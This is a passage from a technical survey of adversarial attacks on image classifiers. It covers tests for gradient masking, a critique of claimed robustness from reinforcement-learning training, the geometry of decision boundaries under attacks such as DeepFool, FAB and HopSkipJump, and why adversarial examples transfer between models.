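Failing either test proves that the measured accuracy is too high, but it doesn't identify the cause. Passing proves much less, because random starting points can make an attack succeed more often as the budget grows, even when the gradient is useless. Suppose PGD attacks the staircase classifier from ten random starting points within the budget. If x can take any value from 0 to 1, each start has a 40% chance of landing on an error, and the attack succeeds 99% of the time. With a budget of 0.2, the chance per start is 5%, and the attack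 succeeds 40% of the time.

Another warning sign, according to Athalye and colleagues, is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker who knows the parameters can ignore them and run the black-box attack, so the white-box attack can't have been the best available. The cause may be a bad step size rather than masking. A black-box attack that does worse doesn't rule out masking, because it may simply be weak. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks, which craft examples on another model, typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore usually can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

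Random sampling has the same weakness. If a gradient attack finds no errors but the model misclassifies one of 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget, the gradient attack has failed. But adversarial examples can occupy such a small part of the region the budget allows that random sampling would miss them on an ordinary undefended model.

More steps should never weaken an attack that keeps the best point it has found. If the attack returns its last point instead, cycling or momentum can make a longer run worse even without masking. Athalye and colleagues also treat FGSM beating an iterative attack as a warning sign. In Rajhans and Khawarev's experiment, however, FGSM beat PGD because PGD's steps were too short to reach the edge of the budget. PGD beating FGSM, the expected result, doesn't rule out masking either. PGD easily beat FGSM on Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed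 network, even though that network had learned to mislead FGSM.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

These tests help assess a recent claim by Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network chooses a label partly at random and training makes that choice more likely if it was correct. When they attacked a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 using PGD with an L2 budget of 7 and 250 steps, accuracy was 5.0% after ordinary training and 55.8% after reinforcement learning.

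Zou and colleagues explain the difference by smaller and less stable gradients. The cosine between gradients at successive steps was around 0.8 on the ordinary network, but dropped to about −0.2 on the other. They also prove that τ steps of size α can raise the loss by at most

α Σₜ ‖gₜ‖₂ + ½Mα²τ

where gₜ is the gradient at step t and M limits the curvature. This bound applies to one run of PGD and doesn't rule out an error that another attack could find. A negative cosine can also mean that the attack is jumping back and forth over a peak, in which case shorter steps might work better.

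Their own tests strongly suggest masking. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, while PGD run directly on the reinforcement-learning network left it at 48.8% in the same comparison. Its advantage over the ordinary network also almost disappeared under Square Attack (12.0% accuracy against 11.6%) and under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (16.7% against 15.4%).

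Their figures for different norms are even harder to reconcile with real robustness. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation with an L∞ size of at most 16/255 has an L2 length of at most

(16/255) × √3072 ≈ 3.48

An attacker with an L2 budget of 3.5 can therefore use every perturbation allowed by an L∞ budget of 16/255. PGD reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 4.2% with the L∞ budget, but only to 65.5% with the L2 budget. If both tests used the same trained network, its true accuracy under attack is at most 4.2% at an L2 budget of 3.5. The same limit applies at an L2 budget of 7, where Zou and colleagues reported 55.8%.

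The L2 attack also seems weak on ordinary networks. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training and pretraining kept 67.6% accuracy at the same budget of 7, slightly more than its reinforcement-learning counterpart. A badly tuned attack would explain the high accuracy of ordinary ResNets more simply than their architecture, which is the explanation Zou and colleagues give.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, an effect called gradient masking. They suggest combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with both kept 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for one trained with adversarial training alone. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so part of this improvement may be real.

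The comparison is still weak, because the adversarial training used only FGSM examples at a budget of 3/255. On CIFAR-100 the combined network was slightly worse than its rival under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It also shows signs of masking, since direct PGD cut its accuracy only to 46.9%, while examples transferred from the network with only adversarial training cut it to 22.6%. Zou and colleagues didn't try an attack designed for their networks, and list this as future work. A simple attack of this kind would start PGD from the transferred examples and use shorter steps.

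## The shape of the decision boundary

Rescaling a network's logits can defeat an attack that follows the loss, but it does not move the decision boundary. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked a defended ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, first using its original logits and then dividing them by a million.

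| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | ε/10 or ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, rescaled logits | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, rescaled logits | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none | 0.3% |

FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, uses the linearised distance to the decision boundary. Any constant that multiplies the logits cancels in this distance, and Croce and Hein prove that FAB therefore returns the same adversarial example however the logits are scaled.

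The steepness of the loss is easy to confuse with the shape of the decision boundary, but it doesn't show where the boundary is or how it bends. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted constant-valued pixels into CIFAR-10 images and found that attacks put most of their perturbation into those pixels. They describe the steep loss at those pixels as "sharp boundaries".

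### Distance, normal and curvature

If a network uses smooth activation functions, the boundary between two classes is almost always a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the input, as Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) note in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at edges.

Let F be the correct class's score minus one wrong class's score, so the boundary between the two classes is where F = 0. The boundary distance r is the L2 length of the shortest perturbation that moves the image onto this boundary. The normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, given by ∇F. Unless pixel limits interfere, the shortest perturbation must be parallel to the normal at the point where it ends, because otherwise a nearby point on the boundary would be closer to the image.

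Curvature measures how the boundary departs from a flat surface. If we move a distance s from a boundary point along the flat surface that touches it there, the gap between the two is about ½ks². The number k depends on the direction of the move. The principal curvatures are its values in n − 1 special directions at right angles to each other, which include the largest and smallest. They are eigenvalues of

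−PHP / ‖∇F‖₂

where H is the Hessian of F and P removes the part of a vector that lies along the normal. The matrix has one further eigenvalue, a zero for the normal itself, which we discard. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R in every direction. The sign is positive where the boundary wraps around the image and negative where it bulges towards the image. Rescaling the logits multiplies H and ∇F by the same factor, so it doesn't change the curvature of the boundary, although it does change the curvature of the loss.

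### Projecting onto a flat approximation

DeepFool treats the boundary as flat. If F is linear, its first step ends at the nearest boundary point. Suppose instead that changing two pixels by u and v gives the correct class a lead of

1 − u − v − 2v²

The gradient at the original image is (−1, −1), and DeepFool steps to (0.5, 0.5). The lead there is −0.5, so the label has changed and the attack stops.

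| Perturbation | Length |
|---|---|
| DeepFool's result, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 |
| Same direction, shortened to the boundary | 0.518 |
| Shortest possible, (0.160, 0.445) | 0.473 |

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found in *SuperDeepFool* that DeepFool's perturbations on real networks were longer than needed to cross the decision boundary and pointed in the wrong direction. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they could shorten the perturbations by roughly a tenth before the success rate dropped sharply. They also measured the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which would be 1 for the shortest perturbation. It averaged 0.89 on the small LeNet, but only 0.14 on the ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a WideResNet.

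The direction goes wrong because nothing in DeepFool keeps it near the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that, with two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a root of F. Each step moves from the current point toward the boundary, regardless of where the original image is.

Even reaching the boundary requires a condition on curvature. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues state that DeepFool's steps converge to a boundary point if one lies within a distance ε of the image and

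ε < (ζ/β)²

where ζ is the smallest length of the gradient within that distance and β limits how fast the gradient changes. The condition can't be right as printed, because it depends on the unit in which we measure pixels. For example, F(x) = arctan(x/100) satisfies it at x = 150 with ε = 151, yet the steps go to −169, then 232, then −511. The real attack would stop at −169, where the label has changed, after moving more than twice as far as necessary. A limit proportional to ζ/β wouldn't depend on the unit.

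SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, then corrects the direction of the perturbation by projecting it onto the gradient at that point. In the example, the gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is (−1, −3), so the perturbation becomes (0.2, 0.6). This is still too long, but shortening it until it just reaches the boundary gives a length of 0.473, the minimum to three decimal places. The correction is exact if the boundary is flat between DeepFool's end point and the nearest point, even if F is far from linear elsewhere.

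On CIFAR-10, this reduced the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10 and raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Alternating single DeepFool steps with single projections gave a median of 0.13, and three projections after each step gave 0.14. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that repeated projections undo some of DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

FAB makes a similar correction at every step. It linearises the boundary at the current point, then finds the point on the resulting plane nearest to the current point and the point on it nearest to the original image. The next point is a weighted average of the two. Whenever the label changes, FAB records the perturbation and moves a tenth of the way back towards the original.

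Apart from a small extra push across the boundary, FAB's first step in the example is the same as DeepFool's. FAB then moves back to (0.45, 0.45) and computes a plane there. The point on this plane nearest to the current point is (0.416, 0.353), and the point nearest to the original image is (0.159, 0.445), which is almost exactly the shortest perturbation. But FAB gives this second point a weight of at most 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, because the plane may be a poor approximation so far from where FAB computed it. The weighted average of the two points has a length of 0.532, and later rounds shorten it further. The low weight means that FAB needs more steps when the boundary is nearly flat, but it limits the error from a poor approximation when the boundary is more curved.

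FAB also keeps pixels within their limits when it projects. DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards, so if a pixel is already at its limit, clipping discards part of the step and the result falls short of the plane. FAB compensates by changing other pixels more.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks at five L2 budgets on each of six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under the Carlini and Wagner attack, 44.9% under PGD and 35.6% under FAB. Gradient masking on one MNIST model contributed to the gaps, but FAB still did best on most measures when that model was excluded. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB, with robust accuracy of 31.8% under PGD and 33.2% under FAB, so using the boundary directly doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

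### Penalties and adjustable budgets

The Carlini and Wagner attack doesn't approximate the boundary at all. With its confidence setting κ at zero, the untargeted L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(F, 0)

Suppose F is linear and its gradient has length G. For a perturbation of length s along the normal, the objective is then s² + cG(r − s) until the perturbation reaches the boundary. This falls until s = cG/2, so if c is less than 2r/G, the attack stops short of the boundary and fails. Otherwise, the minimum is the nearest boundary point. The attack has to search for c because this threshold depends on the scale of the logits and on r, which is unknown.

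On a curved boundary, the attack can settle somewhere else. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, outline a proof of where a successful attack ends on a ReLU network. They assume a large enough c and steps that shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The attack then converges to a stationary point, where no small move lowers the objective to first order. That point must lie on the boundary because, beyond the boundary, the penalty is zero and the distance term alone pulls the image back.

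A stationary point needn't be the nearest boundary point. If the lead is 1 − u − v², the perturbation (1, 0) reaches the boundary and is parallel to the normal there, but (0.5, 0.707) also reaches the boundary and has a length of only 0.866. At (1, 0) the boundary curves around the image with a radius of curvature of 0.5, less than the distance of 1 to the image, so nearby boundary points on either side are closer. The gradient has no v component at v = 0, so it doesn't direct an attack that starts there toward these closer points. Rottmann and colleagues leave open when the stationary points are even local minima.

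They use their result to detect attacks. An image that the attack has moved to the boundary should need only a tiny second perturbation to change its label again. On CIFAR-10, a second L2 attack produced a shorter perturbation for a random attacked image than for a random clean one 99.1% of the time, and 4,997 of 5,000 attacked images returned to their original class. This is good evidence that the first attack stops close to the boundary. It doesn't show that the attack found the closest part of the boundary, because a needlessly long perturbation can end just as close to it.

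DDN and its extension to other norms, FMN, replace the penalty with a budget that changes during the attack. They shrink the budget when the current image fools the model and enlarge it when it doesn't, while using gradient steps to search for a better direction. On a linear classifier the direction never changes, so the budget converges to r as the adjustments get smaller. On a curved boundary the direction and the budget have to converge together, which can take many steps. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' tests on a robust MNIST model, FMN succeeded on 89% of images with 1,000 steps and 68% with 100.

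### Random and worst-case directions

If the boundary is flat and the shortest perturbation that reaches it has length r, a perturbation whose direction has cosine c with the normal needs length r/c. A random direction in n dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√n, so an attacker who adds random noise needs a perturbation about √n times as long as an attacker who knows the normal. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 55 times as long. If the attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(n/m).

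Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this rule also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. We can see roughly how small from the definition of curvature. A random perturbation moves about r√n sideways before it reaches a flat boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with curvature k departs from flatness by ½kr²n. This is small compared with r only if

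krn ≪ 2

For CIFAR-10, the radius of curvature has to be much more than 1,500 times the boundary distance.

The boundary can curve much more than this and still look nearly flat close to the image. Suppose its radius of curvature is 100r in every direction. If the boundary wraps around the image, typical random perturbations reach it at about 12r to 16r, not 55r. If it bulges towards the image, almost every random direction misses it. In both cases the boundary is nearly flat within a few multiples of r, so the difference would hardly affect a gradient attack.

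The condition probably fails by a wide margin in the most sharply curved directions of an ordinary network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues computed the ratio of the largest curvature of the network's output to the length of its gradient, and it averaged 74 for an ordinarily trained network. At a boundary point, this ratio would be an upper limit on the boundary's curvature. A curvature of 74 means a radius of about 0.014, which is much smaller than the median boundary distance of 0.09 that their attack found on an ordinary CIFAR-10 WideResNet. But the effect of random noise depends mostly on the average curvature over all directions, where positive and negative values can cancel.

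### Attacks that see only labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't compute the normal to the boundary and has to find it by trial. Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) introduced in *Decision-based adversarial attacks*, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. It takes a random step at roughly the same distance from the original image, then a small step towards the original. It keeps the result if the label is still wrong, so it learns from each query only whether to keep one random step.

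HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), uses the model's labels to estimate the normal to the decision boundary. It finds a boundary point by repeatedly halving the line between the original image and a misclassified one. It then tries random directions from that point and averages them, giving each direction a plus sign if the resulting label is wrong and a minus sign if it is right. Because every label contributes to the average, the attack generally needs far fewer queries than Boundary Attack.

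We can calculate how many queries a good estimate takes if the boundary is flat. The average has a component of about √(2/(πn)) along the normal and a random error of about 1/√B. A perturbation in the estimated direction therefore reaches the boundary at about

r · √(1 + πn/(2B))

| Queries, B | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0r | 49r |
| 1,000 | 2.4r | 15r |
| 10,000 | 1.2r | 5.0r |
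| 100,000 | 1.02r | 1.8r |

These query counts are for a single estimate. A whole attack makes many estimates as it moves along the boundary, each using fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, even an estimate from 100 queries is far better than a random direction, which reaches the boundary at about 55r. A white-box attack gets the exact local normal from one backward pass.

Curvature adds an error that more queries can't remove. If HopSkipJump tries points at a distance h from a boundary point in n dimensions, a typical direction takes them only h/√n above or below the tangent plane, while a boundary with curvature k departs from that plane by ½kh². For most labels to be right, h must be well below 2/(k√n). But h can't be too small, because the attack locates the boundary only approximately.

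Chen and colleagues show that the bias of the estimate vanishes as h shrinks. They also prove that, with exact normals and suitable step sizes, the L2 attack converges to a stationary point. The Carlini and Wagner attack has the same kind of guarantee, and in both cases the stationary point may not be the nearest adversarial example.

Some later label-only attacks use search paths that allow for a curved boundary. CGBA, by Reza and colleagues (2023), searches along a semicircle whose diameter joins the original image to the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat and the estimated normal is right, the nearest boundary point lies on this semicircle, because the angle in a semicircle is a right angle. If the boundary is curved, the path still begins on the misclassified side and ends at the original image, so it must cross the boundary. Every later point on the path is closer to the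 original image than the starting point is, so the attack makes progress in either case.

### Measuring real boundaries

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary's distance and curvature directly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They then repeated the search for up to 50 perturbations, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. They also tried 100 random directions within each subspace that these perturbations span. They tested ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training.

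Their accuracy figures show how many of the 100 images have an error within a given L2 distance along the first and tenth directions.

| Distance | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

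A single flat boundary can't easily produce this pattern. If it lies at distance r, orthogonal perturbations δ₁, δ₂ and so on that reach it must satisfy

Σₖ (r/‖δₖ‖₂)² ≤ 1

Ten perturbations no longer than 0.25 would therefore require r to be at most 0.079. On at least 43 of the 100 images, the ordinary network's tenth perturbation was no longer than 0.25, but its first was longer than 0.1. On those images, the boundary must be curved or involve several wrong classes, unless the search missed a perturbation at least a fifth shorter than the first one it found. Paiton and colleagues found several wrong classes in the same subspaces.

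Distances also grew smoothly as they added dimensions. They argue that this contradicts the early idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. The evidence from random directions is somewhat weaker than it looks, because they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. For the ordinary network, that could be as many as 60% of the directions, and they may be the ones in which the boundary is far away.

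They measured curvature at boundary points around 50 of the images, using versions of the networks with smooth activation functions. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The curvature was much larger within the subspaces found by the attack than within random ones, which helps explain how the √n rule could roughly hold on a boundary with a few sharp bends. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, and it had a larger effect than the choice of architecture.

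Paiton and colleagues also tested earlier curvature formulas on spheres and claim that the formulas are wrong. One of these, by Poole and colleagues, is the formula given above with the opposite sign. The error Paiton and colleagues report for it is exactly what the extra zero eigenvalue would cause, so the formula itself is sound.

These measurements suggest that attacks should differ more in success rate on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the ordinary network makes an error on every image even along the tenth direction. An attack can therefore succeed without a precise direction, and success rates can't separate good attacks from mediocre ones. On the adversarially trained network, 28 images have an error along the first direction and only four along the tenth, so precision should matter much more.

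Flatter boundaries should also make DeepFool more accurate. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' results on two ImageNet ResNet-50 networks fit this prediction.

| Attack | Median distance, ordinary | Median distance, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 |

DeepFool's median was 3.4 times SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary network and 1.7 times on the adversarially trained one. The Carlini and Wagner attack also came closer to the best result on the adversarially trained network, though it never assumes a flat boundary, so DeepFool's improvement may have another cause. Paiton and colleagues didn't compare attacks, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured curvature at the images instead of at the boundary. A direct test would measure boundary curvature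 and each attack's excess distance on the same images, and check whether DeepFool's excess is largest where the boundary curves most.

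## Transfer to models the attacker cannot see

An attacker who has no access to a target model can attack a surrogate, a model whose gradients they can compute, and hope that the adversarial example also fools the target. Success then depends on both models, and an attack that reaches a higher loss on the surrogate can do worse on the target.

In the curved loss used earlier to test FGSM, changing two pixels by u and v adds u + 0.1v − 3uv to the surrogate's loss. If the unseen model has the same gradient at the original image but no curvature, its loss rises by u + 0.1v. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1, while an iterative attack on the surrogate can instead raise the first by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1.

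| Perturbation | Rise in surrogate's loss | Rise in unseen model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, (0.1, 0.1) | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Iterative, (0.1, −0.1) | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The iterative attack wins on the surrogate by exploiting the term −3uv, which the unseen model lacks.

What the attacker would like to solve is

maximise P[f(x + δ) ≠ y] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is a random choice from the models they might face. They can't compute this probability, so they maximise the loss on one or more surrogates instead. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) calls the average loss over all possible models the population risk and the average over the attacker's surrogates the empirical risk. A proof that one white-box attack beats another is only about the surrogate, so it doesn't tell us which attack transfers better.

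### One step or many

Researchers noticed early that single-step examples could transfer better than iterative ones, and a recent benchmark still finds this. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with an L∞ budget of 16/255, then tested the resulting images on seven other ordinary models and five defences. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. The last column is the plain average over the 12 unseen models.

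| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Average, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 33.1% |

Iterative FGSM was twice as successful as FGSM on the surrogate but less successful on all 12 unseen models. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the iterative method, beat FGSM on 11 of the 12. The usual explanation is that repeated steps overfit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that other models don't share, and that momentum limits this.

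A simpler explanation may be that the perturbations differ in size. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε. Ten steps of ε/10 move a pixel less whenever its gradient changes sign, and if the signs were random, the typical change would be about ε/√10, or 0.32ε. FGSM therefore uses more of the L∞ budget that all the attacks share. Tao and colleagues found that iterative FGSM transferred less well when they increased the number of steps. This may have the same cause, since they also made each step shorter.

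Momentum also makes perturbations larger. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 transfer attacks with PGD at a budget of 16/255 and measured how much each degraded the image. Its figures imply a root-mean-square change per pixel of about 10.0 units for PGD and 14.6 for MI-FGSM, on the 0–255 scale. On DenseNet-121, momentum raised the success rate from 79.6% to 85.7%, and some of that gain may come from the larger perturbation.

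The size of the change can't be the only factor, though. NI, a version of momentum that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, changed pixels by only about 12.7 units and reached 87.2%. DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, reached 99.0% with a change of 10.2 units, almost the same as PGD's. Comparing FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM at equal L2 length would show how much of the difference remains.

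### Interactions between pixels

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, proposed a measure of overfitting based on game theory. It treats each pixel's change as a player and asks how much pairs of players achieve together beyond what each achieves alone. Let v(S) be the rise in the loss when the attack changes only the pixels in the set S. With two pixels, the interaction is

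I = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2})

In the example above, FGSM's perturbation raises the surrogate's loss by 0.1 with the first pixel alone, by 0.01 with the second alone and by 0.08 with both, so I = −0.03. Each pixel's change reduces the other's effect on the loss. For the iterative perturbation the three values are 0.1, −0.01 and 0.12, so I = 0.03. Here the second pixel's change weakens the attack by itself and helps only alongside the first. The pixels don't interact on the unseen model, so the second change weakens the attack there.

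With more pixels, the interaction between two of them is an average of the same difference over the possible sets of other changed pixels. Computing this for every pair would be hopeless, but the mean over all pairs has a short formula:

mean I = (1/(n − 1)) · meanᵢ [v(all) − v(all except i) − v({i})]

The argument is that large interactions should go with poor transfer, because multi-step attacks produce larger interactions than single-step attacks and also transfer worse. Wang, Ren and colleagues offered proofs that momentum and averaging the gradient over random noise both reduce interactions, which would explain why these methods improve transfer.

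The first claim compares m gradient steps of size α with one step of size αm. Both use raw gradients, without the sign and without a budget. We can see why it should often be true from a quadratic loss with gradient g and Hessian H. The interaction between pixels i and j is then exactly Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, and for small α the iterative perturbation is approximately

δ ≈ αm·g + ½α²m(m − 1)·Hg

Compared with the single step, the second term increases δᵀHδ by about α³m²(m − 1)‖Hg‖₂², which is never negative. But δᵀHδ also contains each pixel's own curvature, Hᵢᵢδᵢ², which isn't an interaction, so the interactions themselves can fall. Suppose the loss rises by

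u + 0.5v + u² + 2v² − uv

Two steps of 0.1 times the gradient end at (0.215, 0.11), with an interaction of −0.0237. One step of 0.2 times the gradient ends at (0.2, 0.1), with an interaction of −0.02. The two-step interaction is still slightly lower when both perturbations are rescaled to the same length. This loss is convex, like the cross-entropy of a ReLU network in any region where no unit switches. So the claim can't hold for every loss, and its proof must rely on an approximation or a condition that is missing from the proposition.

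The momentum result applies to a modified MI-FGSM that drops the sign function and moves along the plain average of all gradients so far. On the quadratic loss, this average lags behind the current gradient and halves the second term above, so the perturbation stays closer to the single-step perturbation.

The link between interaction and transfer was originally an empirical finding. Wang, Ren and colleagues attacked two ResNets and tested the perturbations on two DenseNets, then did the reverse. They varied the attack's norm and its penalty on distortion, but stopped every run at the same L2 length so that differences in L2 size could not affect the comparison. In each pair of models, perturbations with smaller interactions raised the unseen model's margin more. Their abstract says that they "discover and prove" this correlation, but their introduction says that they partially prove it.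 *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version by several of the same people, states that the earlier paper did not prove it theoretically.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues derived a closed form for an attack with infinitely many steps and argued that multi-step perturbations have larger interactions between pixels and transfer less. They reasoned that two networks can differ in which class they rank second. An attack on the surrogate coordinates its pixel changes to push the image towards the surrogate's second most likely class, and that coordination doesn't help if the unseen network ranks a different class second. They also argued that twelve existing methods, including momentum, noise averaging and adversarially trained surrogates, all reduce interactions, and that this is the essential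 reason they improve transfer.

That conclusion is too strong. Wang, Ren and colleagues found that random noise has smaller interactions than a multi-step attack of the same size, yet random noise rarely fools a model. Low interaction can therefore help only if the perturbation still raises the loss. The calculation for momentum raises a similar problem, because it puts MI-FGSM's interaction between those of FGSM and iterative FGSM, but MI-FGSM transfers better than both.

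The list of twelve methods also leaves out DI and TI (which uses shifted copies of the image), although the paper's own table of known methods includes them and both did well when Zhao and colleagues tested them fairly. One of the twelve appears to be Activation Attack, which changes the network's internal features instead of its output. In the same tests, it transferred worse than plain PGD, with 61.8% against 79.6% on DenseNet-121. If Activation Attack reduces interactions, the reduction wasn't enough to improve transfer.

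Both papers tested this directly by penalising interactions during the attack, and both reported large gains. In the 2026 benchmark, however, the attack with this penalty had about the same average success rate as MI-FGSM. The correlation may well be real among perturbations of the same type and length, but the evidence that interaction causes the differences between published attacks is weak.

### Flat peaks

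Another explanation is based on an analogy with training networks. Solutions in flat regions of the loss often generalise better to new data, so an adversarial example on a flat peak of the surrogate's loss should transfer better to new models.

Suppose a single number δ between −1 and 1 describes the perturbation, and the surrogate's loss is the larger of

3 − 15|δ − 0.5| and 2 − |δ + 0.5|

Suppose the loss on the model the attacker can see has a sharp peak of height 3 at a perturbation of 0.5 and a broad peak of height 2 at −0.5. An attack that keeps the highest loss it finds will choose the sharp peak. If the unseen model's loss is the same curve shifted by 0.1 in either direction, the perturbation at 0.5 gives a loss of only 1.5 on that model, while the one at −0.5 still gives 1.9.

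Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) looks for such broad peaks by solving

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of min over ‖η‖ ≤ ξ of L(x + δ + η, y)

With ξ = 0.1, the inner minimum is 1.5 at the sharp peak and 1.9 at the broad one. If the unseen model's loss is the surrogate's loss shifted by at most ξ, this minimum is a lower bound on the unseen loss. But two separately trained networks need not be related in this way, and their losses can easily differ by more than a small shift would produce.

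*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) proposes PGN, which replaces the inner minimum with a penalty on the gradient:

maximise L − λ‖∇L‖₂

For an L2 shift of at most ξ, the linear approximation to the inner minimum is L − ξ‖∇L‖₂, so the two objectives nearly agree when λ = ξ and ξ is small. PGN measures the gradient at points around the adversarial example and not just at the example. The gradient at the example alone would not show whether the peak is flat, because it is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp. The PGN paper presents the link between flatness and transfer as a hypothesis to investigate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) treats the success of RAP and PGN as evidence for the link and proposes another attack, MEF.

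In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM succeeded on 38.3% of images, RAP on 53.6%, PGN on 70.6% and MEF on 77.5%, averaged over all 13 models, including the surrogate. MEF was the best of the gradient-based attacks. GRA has no explicit term for flatness but still reached 67.9%. It averages gradients from points near the current image and damps pixels whose sign keeps changing. PGN and MEF also use gradients from many nearby points. The benchmark fixes the number of steps at ten but lets attacks compute different numbers of gradients per step, so we can't separate the benefit of flatness from that of averaging or extra computation.

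### Similar gradients and smooth models

A third group of explanations is about the models. Write g_S and g_U for the loss gradients of the surrogate and the unseen model at the original image, and c for the cosine between them. Suppose M limits the curvature of both losses. A step of length ε along g_S then raises the unseen model's loss by at least

ε·c·‖g_U‖₂ − ½Mε²

A step transfers well if the two models' gradients point in similar directions and both losses are smooth. This follows from the Taylor bound used earlier for single steps.

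We can also limit what any attack could achieve. If a perturbation of length at most ε raises both losses by at least r, and both gradients have length G, then adding the two Taylor bounds gives

ε·G·√((1 + c)/2) + ½Mε² ≥ r

If the gradient similarity c is low and the models are smooth, no small perturbation can fool both. But low similarity protects little against an attacker who knows both models. When the gradients are at right angles and the losses are nearly linear, a perturbation that fools both needs to be only √2 times as long as one that fools a single model. In the same case, an attacker who knows only the surrogate and steps along its gradient barely raises the other model's loss.

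*TRS* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds of this general kind and concludes that transfer between smooth models with dissimilar gradients is guaranteed to be low. It applies this result to defence by training an ensemble whose members have smooth losses and dissimilar gradients. The ensemble was less robust when training only penalised large gradients at the training images than when it also smoothed the loss around those images, which fits the role of M in the inequalities.

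*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) applies a similar lower bound to the choice of surrogate. Models trained on weak adversarial examples tend to be better surrogates than ordinary models, but training on strong ones can make surrogates worse. The paper attributes this to a trade-off in which adversarial training makes the loss smoother but its gradients less like those of ordinary models.

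Results from Zhao and colleagues only partly fit this account. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on two adversarially trained ones, one trained with L2 perturbations and the other with L∞.

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT | L∞-trained defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| L2 adversarial training | 99.1% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 24.8% |
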